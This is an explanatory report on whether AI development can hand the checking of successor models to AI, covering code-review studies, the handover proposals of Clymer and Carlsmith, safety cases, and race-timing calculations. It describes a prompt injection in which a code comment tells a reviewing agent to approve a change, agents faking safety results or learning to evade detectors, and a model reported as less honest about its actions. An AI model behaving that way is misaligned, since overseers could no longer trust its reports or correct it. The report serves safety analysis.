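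The agents also had help from AI reviewers. The one built into the experiment never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the most serious ones among many minor complaints. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their methods, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the built-in reviewer's accuracy remains unknown. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good, and a proper test would need to include good papers as well.

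Mathematics sometimes allows a much firmer check. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a proof about the equations of fluid flow, produced by roughly ten thousand OpenAI agents in 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and checking it took another 17 hours, or 16% of the total. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim. Independent review of the 166-page report was still incomplete when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it.

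### Whether AI help improves human judgement

People could still make the final decision and use AI to reach it faster. Studies of this arrangement often measure whether people like the help, which doesn't show whether their decisions improve. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One gave developers an AI review at the start, and the other only answered their questions. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Reading the AI's review first may save time, but reviewers may also stop looking for problems the AI missed.

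In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The models and tasks are now old, but the result shows that people can sometimes filter out an AI checker's false alarms.

AI help can make each reviewer more accurate while making a group of reviewers less accurate. Suppose three people each reach the right verdict 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among them is right 78% of the time. Now suppose all three always follow an AI adviser that is right 75% of the time. Each person is more accurate, and any two of them agree every time instead of 58% of the time. But the majority vote is right only 75% of the time, because all three now make the same mistakes. A manager who saw more agreement and faster decisions could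 easily believe that review had improved.

To tell whether people are judging accurately or just agreeing with the AI, an experiment would have to give them cases with known answers, including some where the AI's advice is wrong. It could then compare people working alone, the AI alone, and people who see the AI's advice before or after recording their own verdict. If people do well only when the advice is right, they add little to the AI's judgement, and a developer could not count their sign-off as a separate check.

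### Faults that nobody has thought to test for

An experiment with known faults measures how well a checker finds faults of those kinds. If a share k of real faults resembles the ones in the test, the checker's overall miss rate is

k × m₁ + (1 − k) × m₂,

where m₁ is its miss rate for familiar faults and m₂ its miss rate for the others. Suppose that m₁ is 1%, that 90% of real faults are familiar, and that the checker misses 60% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then 6.9%, nearly seven times the rate in the test. The test measures only m₁, and a developer has to guess both k and m₂.

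A developer can try to estimate how many faults remain by comparing two reviewers' findings, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and recatching animals. If two independent reviewers find 20 faults each and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20/4, or 100. Together they have found 36, so about 64 remain. If 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total falls to 25, of which they have found 24. But two AI reviewers may find the same 16 faults because they think alike, and the calculation would then suggest that almost none remained even if many did. The heavy overlap between the AI reviewers of the *Nature* papers is therefore a reason against using this method with AI checkers.

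Automated repair has a similar limit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no test. A test may be missing because the failure is new, or because it was too rare or too mild in earlier models for anyone to study. Some failures may appear only after days of independent work, which would make each experiment much slower than the 30-minute training runs in their study. They suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to predict which new failures the next generation will have.

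Another way to find unexpected faults is to read a model's written reasoning, which may reveal a plan nobody thought to test for. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well this works for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Experimenters can make their tests harder by holding back whole categories of faults while they develop a checker. Sheshadri and colleagues partly did this. They refined their tools on 6 of the 14 behaviours, then tested them on all 14. Success on the other 8 shows that a tool can find faults it wasn't refined on, but somebody still had to think of each of those behaviours before training a model to have it.

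## Proposals for handing over checks and their costs

Some software researchers think AI agents are already good enough to replace most human code review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) proposes that one agent write each change and an independent agent review it. People would look at a change only if an agent was unsure about it or it crossed a set risk threshold. They would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. Bug fixes, small features and routine updates would merge on an agent's approval alone.

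One argument for handing over checks is that human review achieves little. Monperrus cites research in which developers at large organisations spent 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and changes often waited more than a day for useful comments. A study at Microsoft concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors in a program's logic and mainly help colleagues share knowledge and keep code easy to maintain. Monperrus argues that when an agent writes hundreds of plausible lines, reviewers approve them because they look right and the tests pass. This fits what happened at the customer-support software company that set out to double its output, where approvals without comments roughly doubled while detailed reviews per person barely increased.

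There is less evidence that agents would do better. Monperrus ran no new study and relies mainly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, where the best agents went from solving under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench gives agents a description of each problem, while a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on bugs that had caused past incidents, it found that the reviewer would have caught only about a third.

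Monperrus accepts that an agent may silently approve code that would make a person hesitate, and suggests using several independent agents and training them to say when they don't know. Reviewing agents may also share blind spots with the agents that wrote the code. An attacker could hide instructions in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change, and nobody has a complete defence against this. In AI development, the attacker could be the model that wrote the code.

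Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes contain a serious fault, and agents send people 500 changes, including 80 of the faulty ones. At 15 minutes each, people spend 125 hours reviewing, instead of the 2,500 it would take to review every change. If they catch nine in ten of the faults they see, they miss 8, and another 20 never reach them, so 28 get through. Equally careful review of all 10,000 changes would let through only 10. But if reviewers had to rush through them all and caught only half the faults, 50 would get through. Whether the proposal makes code safer therefore depends on how well people were reviewing before.

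### Slowing the work because people answer for it

The software developer Armin Ronacher considered a similar future four months earlier in his essay *The Final Bottleneck* (February 2026). He imagined machines turning customer complaints into code, other machines reviewing it, and people rubber-stamping the results in the morning. He found much of this unappealing.

Ronacher draws on his own experience and on conversations with other developers. OpenClaw, an open-source AI project, had more than 2,500 pull requests open when he wrote. Once a queue gets that long, many changes are too out of date to merge by the time anyone reads them. One option is to limit submissions, as the open-source project Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers do not yet trust.

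His deeper objection is that if machines cannot answer for what they produce, people have to, and they need to understand it to do so. Ronacher considers whether responsibility could shift from individuals to organisations, as it did in the textile industry, where individual weavers stopped answering for bad cloth and the factory replaced it. He does not know whether the same will happen in software. A faulty AI model would be harder to replace than a piece of cloth if it had already helped to build its successors.

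Monperrus and Ronacher both expect that if AI output keeps growing, people will approve it without understanding it. Monperrus would drop human approval for routine work, while Ronacher considers producing less. A manager can also take responsibility for a system without reading everything it makes, but needs good evidence of how often it fails.

### The case for using AI labour on safety

Checking a successor model also requires research into how to make and recognise a safe one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI should do much of this research. His *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up work on capabilities, which produces still better AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next systems safe, measure risk and hold back development when necessary. If only the first loop speeds up, people could soon have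 systems they cannot control, unless they greatly restrain development.

This argument is about what would follow from rapid automation, and it is not evidence that automated safety research works. Some researchers doubt that AI labour can safely help before people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith is more optimistic, but thinks restraint remains extremely important because even automated research takes time.

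He also suggests using that restraint in what he calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions against them. In the 150-day example, AI-paced work runs 16 times as fast in generation 4 as in generation 0. If AI speeds up safety research by the same factor, a 30-day pause in generation 4 allows as much of that research as 480 days at the original speed. But a developer that pauses then also loses more ground, because a rival with 9.4-day cycles completes three generations in the meantime. Waiting for the sweet spot is also risky because a developer that has raced up to that point may not stop.

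In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes two goals a developer might have: an AI that can do alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and "hand-off", when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping that research safe or good. A developer can have such an AI without hand-off. People could evaluate the research as AI produces it and intervene only when they find a problem, so their checks would not delay it. In a later comment, Carlsmith adds that hand-off becomes necessary only when people can no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the work.

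How long people can contribute depends on what they have to judge. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it. When a trusted colleague writes a paper, readers know that the colleague was probably trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this about an AI, so they need to examine its output more closely. People can check experiments fairly well because others can test the results, but conceptual work is much harder to check because they mostly have to think about the argument and often disagree. Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental safety research first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

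### What a developer would have to show

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, sets out conditions for a full handover in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). He asks whether handing over would be safer than keeping human oversight, which is a lower standard than proving it safe. Human overseers make mistakes too, leak secrets and stop paying attention after too many false alarms. On Clymer's account, replacing them improves safety if two conditions hold:

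- the AI agents are better than the people they replace at every skill the work requires;
- the agents are about as safe as they appear in tests, and remain so until the work is finished.

Clymer expects the first condition to be easier to verify. Developers could use the agents for several months and compare their work with that of human staff. They could also remove a year of AI safety research from a model's training data and see whether the agents rediscover the results. Kirgis and colleagues ran a small test of a similar kind with two unpublished papers, and the agents did badly.

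For the second condition, Clymer offers several arguments that a developer could combine. The most direct is that the agents behaved well in tests resembling the real work and were not faking. Another, which does not depend on the agents having good intentions, is that they would monitor and test each other so thoroughly that several would have to misbehave at nearly the same time to do damage. A developer could also have AI systems study the handover under human supervision until further study was unlikely to change their conclusion. It could also reward agents for reporting one another's misconduct. Clymer supports these ideas with reasoning and analogies, not experiments. For example, he compares agents that cannot coordinate an escape to the subjects of a dictator whom almost everyone hates.

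The argument from good behaviour rests on the strong assumption that agents are no more likely to share failures with each other than with people. If they are more likely to, a bad idea could spread through a whole population of copies when a human overseer would have noticed it. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers of scientific papers overlapped in their criticisms. That finding doesn't concern bad intentions, but it gives no reason to assume that AI checkers fail independently.

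A developer can also hand over its checks to AI without deciding to. Clymer imagines AI agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, equal to 5,000 working days of research, while a person still presses the approval button. That person could not tell whether the agents were faking safety results, so the company would in practice have handed over the checks despite the formal sign-off.

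### The first trusted checker and its successors

People have to check the first AI checker themselves, because no trusted AI exists yet to do it. They can plant faults, ask colleagues to try to sabotage its work, and read samples of its records. These methods work better for faults that people can recognise. In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation whose essay judges always reward the most reassuring entry, so that an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them.

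Clymer replied that developers could proceed in small steps. An AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months of work would build and check one that imitates six months of work, and so on. Each AI would face only a small change and would mainly have to find out whether its successor was faking good behaviour. A commenter objected that many researchers working for three months cannot always replace one who works for six, because some reasoning has to be done in sequence. The commenter also said that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this approach years earlier and failed.

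Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably inefficient. He expected developers to train AI mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then adjust it for tasks that are harder to check. His argument that good behaviour on the checkable tasks should carry over to judging a successor again depends on the AI not faking that behaviour.

Another critic argued that detecting the fakery would not be enough. If a developer trains a model until the detector stops reporting a problem, the model may have become honest or may have learned to evade the detector. Clymer suggested using a separate detector to tell which had happened, but the critic doubted that this would settle the question, since the model could fool the second detector too. On Clymer's own account, preventing the early systems from faking is most of what people still have to do, so his proposal makes the first handover the most important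 human check.

In this scheme, each system restricts its successor and tests it on limited tasks before letting it build the next one. People at the start could not control the final systems, but Clymer thinks they could justifiably trust them if every step had been sound. One unsound step could undermine the case for trusting every system after it.

thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. A checker built on Astra 6.1 might have misreported its own checks, so each new checker needs its own tests. A careful developer could use the old checker for some of these tests, if the new one is not too much more capable.

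### Four ways to divide the work

These proposals suggest four broad ways to divide checking between people and AI, each with a different weakness.

| Arrangement | People's hours if AI output doubles | What delays a generation | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | Double | All human review | People approve work they have not understood |
| People check only high-risk work | Double, if the same share is high-risk | Human review of that work | Agents classify a harmful change as routine |
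| AI checks everything, and people read samples and sign off | Stay about the same | AI checks and sign-off | People and AI miss the same fault, or sign-off merely repeats the AI's verdict |
| AI checks and approves everything, and people test the system periodically | Stay about the same | AI checks only | A fault spreads through several generations between tests |

When people check everything, the quality of the checks depends on how well they can sustain their attention. Checking only high-risk work demands less attention, but somebody has to decide which work is high-risk before knowing where the faults are. For example, code that prepares training data may look routine, but an error in it could affect every later model.

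If people only check samples and sign off, human hours can stay level, but a sample of fixed size will usually miss a single rare fault. The person who signs also needs evidence that doesn't all come from the AI checker, such as an outside evaluation or results from tests with planted faults. Without that evidence, the signature meets Ronacher's demand for a responsible person in name only.

Full handover removes the wait for people, but more generations pass between tests as cycles get shorter. Suppose people test the system every 90 days and AI checks add 20% to production time. In the 150-day example, eight generations pass between tests at the speed of generation 4, and about 128 at the speed of generation 8. To keep the number at eight, people would have to test the system every five or six days by generation 8. They might also find the tests harder to design if they had stopped doing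 the research themselves.

A developer can use different arrangements for different decisions. For example, it could let AI approve a faster piece of code that passes fixed tests, but keep human sign-off for a model's first use inside the company.

### The cost of a three-day sign-off

Suppose a developer lets AI do the checking and keeps a human sign-off for each generation. AI checks add 20% to the AI-paced work, and sign-off takes three days. If the AI-paced work takes A days at first and shrinks by a factor of s each generation, the careful developer's cycle in generation n lasts

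1.2 × A/sⁿ + 3 days.

A rival that skips the checks needs A/sⁿ days, so the careful developer's cycle is 1.2 + 3 × sⁿ/A times as long.

The 20% matches the estimated computing overhead of OpenAI's monitoring. But that overhead does not measure calendar time, and the monitoring looks for dangerous actions, not research errors. Full checks could take much longer, or they could cause little delay if they ran on separate chips while the work continued.

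The table uses the earlier example, with 150 days of AI-paced work that halves each generation.

| Generation | Rival's cycle (days) | Careful cycle with 30 days of human checks | Careful cycle with AI checks and sign-off | AI-checked cycle ÷ rival's | Same ratio with a shared 60-day floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 180 | 183 | 1.2 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 48 | 1.3 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 39.4 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
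| 6 | 2.3 | 32.3 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 30.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 1.05 |

At first, handing checks over to AI makes the cycle slightly longer, because AI checks and sign-off together take 33 days instead of 30. By generation 4, it saves 25 days per cycle, and the careful developer's cycle is only 1.5 times as long as its rival's. But sign-off still takes three days as the other steps get faster. In generation 6 it takes longer than the AI-paced work and AI checks combined, and in generation 8 it makes up 81% of the careful developer's cycle. The cycle is then 6.3 times as long as the rival's, compared with 52 times if human checks still took 30 days.

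The rival needs a total of 299 days to complete generations 0 to 8, the careful developer with AI checks needs 386, and the careful developer with human checks needs 569. The developer with AI checks finishes 87 days after the rival, with 60 of those days due to the checks and 27 to the sign-offs. A developer that expected to stop at generation 8 would therefore gain more from faster AI checks than from faster sign-off. If the cycles kept shrinking after that, sign-off would soon matter much more.

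The 60-day floor for training and similar steps almost removes the problem. In generation 8, the careful developer's cycle takes 63.7 days and the rival's takes 60.6, a ratio of 1.05. This assumes that the AI checks do not slow the training. If they added 20% to those 60 days as well, the ratio would be 1.25 but would stay close to that level in later generations.

Without a floor, sign-off would have to get faster. For the careful developer's cycle to stay within 1.5 times the rival's, sign-off could take at most 30% as long as the AI-paced work, or 2.8 days in generation 4 and about four hours in generation 8. People might manage this if a trusted AI checker had already prepared the evidence and the decision was simple, but they would have little time to question what they read.

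One sign-off could also cover several generations. At the speed of generation 8, each sign-off would have to cover about 17 generations to keep the ratio at 1.5. People would be approving a set of limits within which AI could keep replacing itself, which comes close to full handover. Alternatively, people could decide about each generation while the next was at work, much as Carlsmith suggests for research. This would bring the ratio down to 1.2, but four more generations would be finished before people decided about the first.

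### Safety cases for continuing training

A developer can also slow the work until the checks can keep up. One way is to require a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power.

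In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make an AI model harder to analyse than an aircraft. The proposal draws on OpenAI's experience of incidents during training, but no one has yet published a test of how many faults such documents would catch.

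The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the checks OpenAI wants. AI agents and people would both review training data. Developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further work if the rate passed a set limit. They would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. Many of these checks could run at AI speed, but people would still have to weigh the results.

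Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. That partly addresses Ronacher's concern, since named people would have a personal reason to understand what they approve. Waiting for several managers to decide could also add delay. If each of three managers has an 80% chance of being ready within a day, all three will be ready within a day only about half the time.

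OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, including the data it generated and the answers it graded. This would make it much easier to undo a fault passed on to a successor model. It would reduce the harm from a wrong approval, though it would not speed up the check.

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model inside or outside the company. In its November rules for those stages, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. A developer following this approach could approve a contained training run on weaker evidence than it would need to let the model work freely on its successor. The blogger thezvi was unsure that OpenAI's safety cases would be enough, but thought that fully carrying them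 out would greatly improve on current practice.

### Outside evaluators and a shared pace

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match this.

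Embedded evaluators could start work before a model was finished, so their checks need not all fall at the end of a cycle. They could also help test the first trusted AI checker, since outsiders have less to gain than a hurried developer from trusting it too soon. The closest published trial is METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the two groups found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. The pilot covered only monitoring, though. Evaluators embedded in a company with three-day cycles would need AI help to keep up, and would then face the same question of which AI to trust.

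Coordinating the pace could help more with the time problem, because an agreed minimum interval between generations would work like the 60-day floor. If developers agreed to start a new generation at most once every 60 days, generation 4 would have more than 20 days to spare, since its AI-paced work takes 9.4 days and its human checks take 30. The careful developer could then keep all its human checks without falling behind a rival that follows the same rule. But a rival that ignores the rule could complete six generations in those 60 days.

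The same objection applies to any developer that slows down alone. OpenAI raised it in a proposal for shared thresholds, described in the AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Before passing each threshold, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. If rivals had to meet the same requirements, a developer would lose less ground by taking time to check. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it.

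Companies had taken some steps towards coordination before then. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman called for common safety standards in August and said OpenAI would keep working on safety independently in the meantime. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. Such a body could define what counts as an adequate check, but it would also need a way to verify compliance inside each company. This is because a developer can use a new model for research long before outsiders know it exists.

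A developer could also make its restraint conditional on what others do. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. This condition would have limited Anthropic's risk of falling behind, but it would also have ended the delay on 17 November, when OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra. The proposal concerned releases, which rivals can see. A similar promise about internal use would be much harder to check without evaluators inside both companies.
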